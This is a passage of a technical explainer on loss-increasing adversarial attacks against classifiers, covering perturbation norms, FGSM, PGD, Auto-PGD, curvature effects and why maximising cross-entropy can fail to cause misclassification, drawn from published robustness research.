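# Loss-increasing adversarial attacks on classifiers: how the attack objective depends on the loss function and the data

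## The attacker's maximisation problem

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, an email or a PDF file, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input, usually a small one, that makes the classifier do worse. Most attackers measure "worse" with a loss function, which is low when the classifier gives the correct class a high score relative to the others and grows as that relative score falls. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to make the average loss over many examples low. A loss-increasing attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input, within some limit, to make the loss as high as possible. The change that achieves this depends on the loss function the attacker picks and on the data, which includes the input, its label and the distribution that inputs come from.

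The idea is older than modern neural networks. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, linear classifiers were known to be vulnerable before 2010, with spam filters as the running example. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first published in 2013, extended the attack to non-linear models. They used gradient descent on a malware detector's score to make malicious PDF files pass as legitimate. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that hardly perceptible changes to a picture could make an image classifier give a wrong answer of their choosing, and they coined the term "adversarial examples". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step that takes little computation. Most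 researchers now start from the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the attack as the inner part of a larger problem whose outer part is training. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still uses this formulation.

### Scores, probabilities and losses

Take a classifier f with K classes. For an input x, which is a list of d numbers, f outputs K raw scores z_1, …, z_K, called logits, and its prediction is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

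p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The data come as labelled samples (x, y), where y is the correct class. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out in terms of the logits:

CE(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

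The zero-one loss is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its average over the data is the error rate.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. The probability of cat is then 0.84 and the cross-entropy is 0.17. If an attacker shifts the logits to 2, 1.9 and 0, the cross-entropy rises to 0.71, but the prediction is still cat, so the zero-one loss is still 0. At 1.8, 2 and 0, the prediction changes to dog, the cross-entropy is 0.87 and the zero-one loss is 1. The zero-one loss is flat on both sides of this jump, so an attacker can't use its slope to find which way to move. Attackers therefore maximise a smooth surrogate loss instead, most commonly cross-entropy.

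With a loss L and a perturbation δ, the attacker's problem is:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ a valid input

The attacker varies only δ, while the weights, the input x and the label y are fixed. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of δ. For images and cross-entropy, a maximum always exists because the loss is continuous and the permitted set is closed and bounded, though more than one δ may reach it.

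### Norms and budgets

Two norms dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate of the input. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. (Some work uses ℓ0, which for an image counts the altered pixels and ignores how much each one moves.)

Digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker change all the colour values at once, each by up to 8 levels. The validity condition limits changes near the ends of the scale, so a value at level 250 can fall to 242 but rise only to 255.

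*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defended models, sets ε to 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. These limits allow different attacks. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Moving every number by 8/255 gives a change with a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker could instead move a single number by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit rules out.

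Benchmark designers choose the budget ε small enough that a picture of a cat should still show a cat after any permitted change, so that a different prediction is a mistake. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend their use because a classifier that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. In malware detection, changes may not need to be small, because the attacker's requirement is that the program still does its damage. Biggio and colleagues add that removing content from a PDF file is not feasible, so some features can only increase. In such cases the maximisation has the same form but a different permitted set.

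### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the loss and its gradient at any input. Research normally assumes this access. Carlini and colleagues justify the assumption by Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. They also point out that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to less informed ones, but not the other way round. In the limited-knowledge scenario of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker doesn't have the model, so they collect similar data, ideally label them by querying the real classifier, train a substitute on them, and attack the substitute.

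An untargeted attack counts any wrong class as a success, and the attacker raises the loss for the true label y. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t and lowers the loss for t. Carlini and Wagner (2016) regard the untargeted version as weaker in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, since one can run a targeted attack for each wrong class and keep the closest result. The choice also depends on the application. Someone hiding malware wants "malicious" to become "benign" and has little use for the reverse. An attacker can also use a target only to guide the search, steering towards t but accepting any misclassification found on the way, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

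### Raising the loss, causing an error, finding the smallest change

People describe the attacker's aim in ways that sound alike and are not the same problem:

- Raise the loss: among all δ within the budget, find one with the highest L(f(x + δ), y).
- Cause an error within the budget: find any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for which the prediction differs from y. This amounts to maximising the zero-one loss.
- Find the smallest change that causes an error: minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ for which the prediction differs from y. There is no ε here.

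The confusion between maximising the loss and minimising the perturbation goes back to Szegedy and colleagues' paper. Its abstract describes perturbations "found by maximizing the network's prediction error", but the problem in the body is to minimise the perturbation's ℓ2 length subject to the classifier giving a chosen target label. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the length and the loss for the target label, and tuned the weight by a line search. The loss appears only as a penalty term, and the attack lowers it because it is computed for the target label.

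The size of the smallest change that causes an error determines whether an error exists within a given budget. If r(x) is the length of that change for input x, an error exists within the budget ε exactly when r(x) ≤ ε. Knowing r(x) for each input therefore answers the question for every budget, and Scionis and colleagues use this to plot the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack as ε grows. They argue that a single ε can mislead. When they moved ε away from the benchmark's reference value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking.

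Raising the loss is more loosely related to the other two goals, as the example of the cat with logits 2, 1.9 and 0 shows. But for some attackers, a high loss is useful in itself. Biggio and colleagues observe that a sample which only just crosses the decision boundary is easy to stop, because the defender only has to adjust the threshold slightly. They argue that the attacker should keep going until the classifier misclassifies the sample with high confidence.

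### Adversarial risk and robust accuracy

Adversarial risk extends the problem from one input to a whole data distribution D. It is the average, over samples drawn from D, of the highest loss reachable within the budget:

R(f) = E over (x, y) from D of [ max over permitted δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

If L is the zero-one loss, the risk is the share of inputs that the classifier misclassifies under at least one permitted change, and robust accuracy is one minus that share. Since δ = 0 is always permitted, inputs that the classifier gets wrong when unchanged also count as errors, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. The gap is usually wide. Across the 98 models that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found a mean accuracy of 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under attack.

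Computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, according to Croce and colleagues, so in practice researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because an attack that finds no error on an input has not proved that none exists. Similarly, the loss that an attack reaches is a lower bound on the true adversarial risk. These bounds can be very loose. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used a stronger attack to reduce the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 defence from the 75% reported in its original evaluation to below 10%. Corrections for leading models are now much smaller. One model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four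 attacks, and 73.10% under a stronger attack, which drops it to second place behind a model at 73.71%.

Adversarial risk has several definitions. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) compares versions in which the adversary moves each point to the worst place nearby, applies a fixed or random rule to all points, or shifts the entire distribution. It proves that these versions agree under suitable conditions, and that the formula above is not well defined for every classifier and loss unless measurability is handled carefully. In all of these versions, the adversary can move each point by at most ε.

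### Why many losses share one best perturbation

Separate limits make the attacker's job simpler than it looks. Suppose there are n inputs and the attacker wants the highest total loss. Nothing spent on one input reduces what is available for another, so the total is highest exactly when each term is highest, and the problem splits into n independent ones. (An attacker with one budget to divide among all the inputs faces a different problem.)

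Much of the exact form of the loss does not affect which perturbation is best. If φ is a strictly increasing function, the loss and φ(loss) rank all the permitted perturbations of a given input in the same order, so the same perturbation maximises both. For example, −log p_y is a strictly increasing function of −p_y, and both are highest where the probability of the true class is lowest. The same argument connects the early work on malware to the later formulation. For a malicious file and a two-class detector, minimising the detector's score is the same problem as maximising any loss that strictly decreases as the score rises.

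The same input maximises −log p_y and −p_y, but real attackers have to search for it. The gradient of −log p_y is the gradient of −p_y divided by p_y, so the two point the same way, but at p_y = 0.01 the gradient of −log p_y is a hundred times longer. A search that uses only the gradient's direction takes the same path with either loss, while one that scales its steps by the gradient's length takes different steps. If the gradient is short enough, the computer rounds it to zero and the search stops.

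The equivalence also does not carry over to the average loss. If an attack lowers p_y from 0.9 to 0.5 on one input and from 0.1 to 0.01 on another, the first input accounts for most of the increase in −p_y (0.40 against 0.09), but the second accounts for most of the increase in −log p_y (2.30 against 0.59). The two losses could therefore rank models differently by average loss, even when the perturbations are identical.

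Replacing one loss with another can change which perturbation is best if the two are not strictly increasing functions of each other. The zero-one loss takes only two values, so it cannot be a strictly increasing function of cross-entropy. The margin loss, which is the largest logit among the other classes minus the true class's logit, is a strictly increasing function of cross-entropy when there are two classes but not when there are more.

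The loss and the data affect the attack in several ways. The gradient of the loss at a given input sets the search direction. The label determines the class whose score the attacker tries to lower, and an attacker who does not know the true label has to guess it. The choice of loss can change which perturbation is the maximiser. If several perturbations tie, the one the attacker finds depends on where the search starts and the path it takes. The average loss under attack depends on the data distribution as well as the choice of loss. For the same classifier and perturbation budget, the zero-one risk under attack is higher on data that often fall close to the decision boundary than on data that rarely do.

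## How the loss is raised: linear classifiers, gradients and repeated steps

For a linear classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, the attacker can find the worst perturbation in closed form. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a vector of d weights and b is a constant, and predicts the sign of the score. The score corresponds to the difference between the two logits, so the margin on a sample is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. Neural networks are not linear, but the usual attacks on them treat the loss as linear over each small step.

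### The exact solution for a linear classifier

Adding δ to the input changes the margin from m to m + y(w·δ). The change does not depend on x, so the best δ depends only on the weights, the label and the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change each coordinate independently by up to ε, and the margin falls most when δ_i = −ε y sign(w_i). Each coordinate then lowers the margin by ε|w_i|, so the total reduction is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of w. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best δ has length ε and points along −y w, which lowers the margin by ε times the ℓ2 norm of w.

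The dual norm covers both cases. For a given norm on perturbations, the dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest value that w·u can take over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The worst perturbation lowers the margin by

Δ = ε‖w‖*

With weights (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, Δ is 0.7 for an ℓ∞ attacker and 0.5 for an ℓ2 attacker. These formulas ignore the limits on valid inputs. Under an ℓ∞ budget, a coordinate near the end of its range moves only as far as the range allows. The formula also gives m / ‖w‖* as the size of the smallest change that brings a correctly classified input to the decision boundary.

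If a loss h decreases as the margin grows, the attacker maximises it by lowering the margin as far as possible, which raises the loss from h(m) to h(m − Δ). For the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes, the worst case under an ℓ∞ budget is log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁)). *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) starts from this formula because it removes the inner maximisation from the training problem. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for any convex loss. The attacker can reach every score within Δ of the original, and a convex function on an interval is highest at one of the two ends, so the worst-case loss is the larger of the losses at those ends.

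The table shows three samples attacked with Δ = 1. Each cell gives the loss before the attack, the highest loss within the budget, and the rise.

| Loss | m = 0.5 | m = 3 | m = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + exp(−m)) | 0.47 → 0.97 (+0.50) | 0.05 → 0.13 (+0.08) | 3.05 → 4.02 (+0.97) |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | 0.50 → 1.50 (+1.00) | 0 → 0 (0) | 4.00 → 5.00 (+1.00) |
| Exponential, exp(−m) | 0.61 → 1.65 (+1.04) | 0.05 → 0.14 (+0.09) | 20.09 → 54.60 (+34.51) |
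| Zero-one | 0 → 1 (+1) | 0 → 0 (0) | 1 → 1 (0) |
| Squared, (1 − m)² | 0.25 → 2.25 (+2.00) | 4.00 → 9.00 (+5.00) | 16.00 → 25.00 (+9.00) |

For the logistic, hinge, exponential and zero-one losses, the same perturbation maximises the loss in every column, and it lowers the margin by exactly 1. The losses differ in how much they rise as a result. Only the sample at m = 0.5 goes from correctly classified to misclassified, yet the logistic loss rises almost twice as much on the sample at m = −3, which was already misclassified. That sample accounts for 97% of the total rise in the exponential loss. At m = 3 the hinge loss is zero throughout the attacker's range, so every permitted perturbation gives the same loss and the gradient gives no direction to move in.

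The squared loss behaves differently because it penalises any distance from m = 1, including margins above 1. At m = 3, lowering the margin to 2 would cut the loss from 4 to 1, while raising it to 4 would increase the loss to 9. Maximising the squared loss therefore pushes every sample with a margin above 1 further into its correct class, which is the opposite of what an attacker who wants errors needs. In general, the attacked loss is (|1 − m| + Δ)², the classification form of a result that Ribeiro and colleagues use for regression.

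Δ can be large even when ε is small. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that if the d weights have average magnitude a, an ℓ∞ attacker changes the score by ε × a × d, which grows with the number of coordinates even though each changes by at most ε. They trained a logistic regression classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the classifier misclassified 1.6% of unchanged images and 99% of worst-case images at ε = 0.25.

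With more than two classes, an attacker can still maximize the margin loss of a linear model exactly by solving the two-class problem for each wrong class j, with weights w_y − w_j, and keeping the perturbation that gives the lowest margin. Cross-entropy doesn't split into two-class problems this way because it depends on all the logits at once, and a single perturbation usually can't line up with the weights of every class.

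### The first-order estimate for neural networks

Over a short enough distance, a straight line approximates the loss of a neural network well. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of d numbers that gives the rate at which the loss rises as each coordinate increases. For a small δ,

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g·δ

Maximising g·δ within the budget is the same problem as for the linear classifier, with g in place of −y w. The estimated rise in the loss is therefore ε‖g‖*, which is ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ attacker and ε times its ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 attacker.

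*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) points out that the attacker's small changes add up, while random ones mostly cancel. If the loss has a gradient of size 0.01 with respect to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, the worst perturbation at ε = 8/255 raises the estimated loss by 0.96. Moving every number by 8/255 in a random direction instead typically changes the estimate by about 0.017, or 55 times less.

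The chain rule shows where the loss function and the data enter the gradient. For cross-entropy,

g = Jᵀ(p − e_y)

Here p is the list of class probabilities, and e_y is the one-hot label, a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes with each input coordinate, with one row per logit. The loss factor, p − e_y, comes from cross-entropy, and a different loss would give a different vector. J is the model factor and stays the same whichever loss the attacker picks. The label enters through e_y, while the input affects both p and J.

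The earlier cat picture has logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. Its cross-entropy loss factor is (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042), so the gradient combines a direction that lowers the cat logit with directions that raise the dog logit and, less strongly, the frog logit. The margin loss factor is (−1, 1, 0), so the frog logit does not contribute to that gradient. The two gradients generally point in different directions, so the resulting perturbations can differ too. The cross-entropy factor also shrinks towards zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1, which can stall an attack on a very confident classifier.

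The first-order estimate of the rise in loss is inexact even in the two-class linear case, where the decreasing losses in the table agree on the perturbation. With Δ = 1, the estimated rise in the logistic loss is 0.38 at m = 0.5 (true rise 0.50), 0.05 at m = 3 (true rise 0.08) and 0.95 at m = −3 (true rise 0.97). The estimates are too low because the logistic loss gets steeper as the margin falls.

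### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the linear solution directly. The attacker computes g once and sets

δ = ε sign(g)

so that every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. For images, the attacker then clips the result to the valid range of pixel values. Computing g takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass, the same procedure that training uses to find gradients for the weights. The ℓ2 counterpart is δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂.

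Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM to test their view that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, not because they are highly non-linear, as others had suspected. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it caused an error rate of 99.9% in a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network, a deeper model made of piecewise linear units, which had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This budget is generous by current standards, but they justified it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits. The results support the linear explanation insofar as one straight step was enough to cause these errors. They don't show how much higher the loss could have gone, because FGSM uses the loss gradient only at the starting point.

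### Gradient size and measured vulnerability

If the first-order estimate is good, networks with larger input gradients should be easier to attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training many convolutional networks with the same architecture but different defences. Some defences penalised large gradients and others trained on attacked images, and the strength of each was varied. For each network, they measured the average dual norm of the gradient and the vulnerability, which is the share of inputs whose predicted class an attack could change. Networks with similar average gradient norms had similar vulnerability, whichever defence was used, even though the attack took several steps and was not limited to the first-order solution.

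The attack's budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the 8/255 in common use today. A straight-line approximation tends to be more accurate over smaller changes, so the close fit does not show that the approximation is equally good at 8/255.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues asked how the gradient norm depends on the number of input coordinates, d. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument implies that the norm grows in proportion to d if the typical weight keeps its size. In practice, networks are usually initialised with smaller weights when there are more inputs, to keep signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. A unit with d inputs starts with weights of typical size 1/√d. The absolute values of these d weights add up to about √d, so an ℓ∞ attacker's effect on the unit grows as the square root of d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the norm of the loss gradient grows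 at the same rate in a wide class of feedforward networks at initialisation, almost regardless of how the layers connect.

To see whether training removes the effect, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks on each size. The average ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it, while accuracy on clean images stayed the same. The enlarged images contain no new information, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks rather than harder data.

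The proof assumes ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, and a particular random initialisation. It does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. Average pooling dampens the gradients, and stronger adversarial training weakened their dependence on dimension until it disappeared, though accuracy began to fall at about that point. During training, the gradient norms decreased on the training images but increased on the test images, so an estimate of vulnerability from training images would be too low.

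### Projected gradient descent

FGSM commits the whole budget to one gradient. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of the paths that multi-step attacks follow, notes that later work found FGSM to underestimate worst-case vulnerability. The standard alternative is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Under an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

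1. Start at the original input or, more often, at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the point back into the permitted set: bring any coordinate more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and clip it to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

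The word "descent" comes from minimisation, and it still applies because raising the loss is the same as minimising its negative. Under an ℓ2 budget, step 3 moves along g / ‖g‖₂, and step 4 scales the whole perturbation down to length ε if it is longer than that.

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. If its gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 and stays there, at the limit. If the gradient turns negative at 0.52 because other pixels have changed, it moves back to 0.51. FGSM would have moved it to 0.53 in its single step.

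The loss of a neural network can have many local maxima within the budget, points where no small move raises it further, so the result of PGD may depend on where it starts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that attackers often run PGD from several random starts because a single run may fail. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The resulting perturbations were far apart, with angles close to 90° between them, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but accepted that isolated higher maxima could exist.

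Even when runs agree, they could all have stopped below the maximum loss, because they share a search method. Croce and Hein later attacked the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models that Mądry's group had trained for robustness, and two other models. They used PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and tried seven fixed step sizes for 1,000 iterations each. The loss tended to level off below the value a better search method reached.

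### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed this better search, Auto-PGD, so that the user chooses only the number of iterations. It replaces the fixed step size with a rule that adjusts the step size based on the search's progress.

The first steps have size 2ε, large enough to cross the permitted set. Each update gives a weight of 0.75 to the new projected gradient step and 0.25 to the previous movement. At certain checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

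- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

Whenever it halves the step size, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps cover a smaller area, so it makes sense to search around the best point found. These restarts differ from PGD's random restarts, which discard the previous path and begin at a new random point.

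The checkpoints get closer together as the run goes on. With 100 iterations, they fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. A longer run therefore spends more iterations on large exploratory steps. In the paper's tests, the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher.

With cross-entropy as the objective, Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 defended models. The average gain was small, with a mean robust accuracy of 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that was most often the best. Most of the models on which Auto-PGD did worse had defences that obscure the gradient, and a constant, extreme step size of 2ε worked better on these. Auto-PGD's main advantage is that users don't have to tune the step size for each model.

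### How curvature breaks the estimate

A straight line stops being a good guide once the gradient changes appreciably between x and x + δ. An appendix to *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), a paper on selecting input features, works out how large the error can be. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most C times the distance moved. A fraction t of the way along δ, it differs from g by at most C t‖δ‖₂, so the slope along the path is off by at most C t‖δ‖₂². Adding this up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

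|actual change in loss − g·δ| ≤ (C/2)‖δ‖₂²

Doubling the budget doubles the estimated rise but quadruples the possible error. The possible error also depends on the norm. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74 and therefore an error of up to 1.5C, twelve times the 0.125C possible under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The bound requires a gradient that changes smoothly. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite C bounds its change there.

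The loss function and the network both contribute to the curvature, and the loss function's share is easy to bound. If z is the list of logits and an attack changes it by v, You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, show that

CE(z + v) ≤ CE(z) + v·(p − e_y) + ¼‖v‖₂²

Cross-entropy is also convex in the logits, so dropping the last term turns the right-hand side into a lower bound. When the cat picture's logits move from (3, 1, 0) to (2, 1.9, 0), the lower bound is 0.43, the upper bound is 0.88, and the true loss is 0.71. Both bounds hold for any network, but they require knowing the change in the logits, which is hard to predict from δ when the network is strongly curved.

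When the loss curves downwards along the attack direction, a full-budget step can go past the peak. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe extreme cases in networks trained on single-step attacks. Such training sometimes ends in catastrophic overfitting, where a network resists FGSM but has almost no robustness to PGD. They ran FGSM with different budgets on one of these overfitted networks, trained at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation a smaller one does. At 6/255, FGSM was therefore stepping past misclassified images closer to the original. Some of the "adversarial" images had a lower loss than the clean ones.

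A quadratic approximation shows where the step should have ended. Let s = sign(g), and suppose the attacker takes a trial step of size α₀ along s and computes the gradient g′ there. The ratio q = (s·g′) / ‖g‖₁ compares the slope along s after the step with the slope before it. If q is below 1, the slope is falling, and on a quadratic surface it reaches zero at a step size of

α* = α₀ / (1 − q)

If q is 1 or more, the loss is not flattening and the largest permitted step is best. If a trial step of 0.02 instead cuts the slope to a quarter, the peak is at 0.027, and an FGSM step of 8/255, or 0.031, overshoots it. Teymourian and colleagues use this formula to set the step size during training, taking g′ from the previous batch of images, where training has already computed it. The method therefore adds almost no computation, but the step size is only approximate for the current batch.

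Curvature can also turn the gradient, so that the best direction at the end of the step differs from the one at the start. Teymourian and colleagues show that, for a small step, the cosine of the angle between the old and new gradients falls below 1 by an amount that grows with the square of the step size. Recomputing the gradient, as PGD does, can correct this, but a better step size does not. Mądry and colleagues had already found cases where the turn was drastic. Some of the perturbations that PGD reached had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original input, so they should lower the loss according to the first-order estimate.

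PGD still relies on a linear estimate of the loss within each step. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) proves that, when the loss is smooth, the sum of the gradient norms along PGD's path limits how much the loss can rise on that path. The limit is therefore lower for a network with small gradients along the path. It applies only to the path that PGD took, and a different start or objective could lead to a higher loss.

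Some curvature seems to make a network more robust, so a defender shouldn't necessarily make it as flat as possible. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the curvature of a network's activation functions, the non-linear functions that its units apply. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the largest second derivative was between about 4 and 10, across two architectures, two datasets and three methods of adversarial training. Below that range, they argue, the network can't represent complicated enough functions. Their explanation for the decline above it concerns how the loss curves as the *weights* change, so it does not bound the error in an attacker's first-order estimate. They trained each setting only once.

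The curvature an attacker encounters also depends on the data. When Teymourian and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, their formula almost always gave the largest allowed step, which suggests that the loss was close to linear over that distance. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images with finer textures and more similar classes, the step size kept rising and falling under the same perturbation budget and settings.

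## When a higher loss does not produce a wrong prediction

Curvature and local maxima can prevent an attacker from reaching the highest loss. But with more than two classes, even the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy within the budget may leave the prediction correct, while another permitted perturbation with a lower loss would cause an error.

### Losses that leave the prediction open

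Cross-entropy depends only on p_y, the probability of the true class, while the prediction depends on whether another class has a higher probability. If the prediction is right, p_y is the largest of K probabilities that add up to 1, so it is above 1/K and the loss is below log K. If the prediction is wrong, another class has a probability at least as high as p_y, so p_y is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least log 2.

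*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither limit can be tightened. The loss on a correct prediction can come arbitrarily close to log K when all K classes have nearly equal probability, and the loss on a wrong prediction can fall to log 2 when the true class and one rival share almost all the probability. A loss below log 2 guarantees a correct prediction and a loss above log K guarantees a wrong one, but a loss in between can occur with either. That range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and from 0.69 to 6.91 for a thousand.

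Suppose an attacker on a ten-class problem can reach two outputs. Output A gives the true class a probability of 0.12 and each of the other nine classes about 0.098, so the prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy loss is 2.12. Output B gives the true class 0.45 and one other class 0.55, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A and so fails to cause a wrong prediction.

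Rewriting the loss shows where the two aims part:

CE = log(1 + sum over rivals k of exp(z_k − z_y))

Each term in the sum is a rival class's probability divided by the true class's. In A, nine ratios of 0.81 add up to 7.3. In B, the sum is a single ratio of 1.22. An error requires at least one ratio above 1, but many ratios below 1 can raise the cross-entropy just as much.

The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most K − 1 times as large. If M is the margin loss, then

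log(1 + exp(M)) ≤ CE ≤ log(1 + (K − 1) exp(M))

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy gives up at most log(K − 1) of margin loss, which is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. If some permitted perturbation has a margin loss above log(K − 1), the cross-entropy maximiser must therefore be an error too. The exact maximum can miss an error only on inputs where errors are possible but none has a margin loss above that threshold. This may seldom matter on undefended networks. The maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. At that confidence the cross-entropy is at least 3.7, well above the 2.30 that guarantees an error for ten classes.

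With two classes, K − 1 is 1, so the two bounds coincide and the undecided range shrinks to the single value log 2. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + exp(M)), which rises whenever the margin loss does. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) checks this on a two-class detector. PGD with gradient signs reduced the detector's macro-F1, a class-averaged score where 1 is perfect, to 0.033 with either loss. The two gradients differ only by a positive factor, so they have the same signs and the attacks take the same steps.

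### The case against maximising an upper bound

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, attribute the problem to using the training loss as the attack objective. Training losses are usually upper bounds on the zero-one loss. Cross-entropy is an upper bound after division by log 2, because every error has a cross-entropy of at least log 2. Minimising an upper bound helps the defender because it limits the error rate: if the average bound is 0.1, the error rate is at most 10%. Maximising the bound does not guarantee the attacker an error, since the bound can rise while the zero-one loss stays at 0. Robey and colleagues conclude that the defender should minimise an upper bound while the attacker maximises a lower bound or, better, the error itself.

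They illustrate this with a pair of outputs much like A and B. As the number of classes grows, the loss of the nearly uniform correct output grows without limit, while the loss of the wrong output stays close to log 2. The example assumes that the attacker can reach both outputs, so it alone does not show that the problem arises in any particular classifier.

An appendix to their paper contains one. A linear classifier with two input coordinates and three classes has logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the logits to (1 − δ₂, −δ₁, δ₁).

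| Perturbation | Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | 0.55 | −1.00 | right |
| (0, 0.8), the highest cross-entropy | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | −0.20 | right |
| (0.57, 0.57), the highest margin loss | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | 0.13 | wrong |

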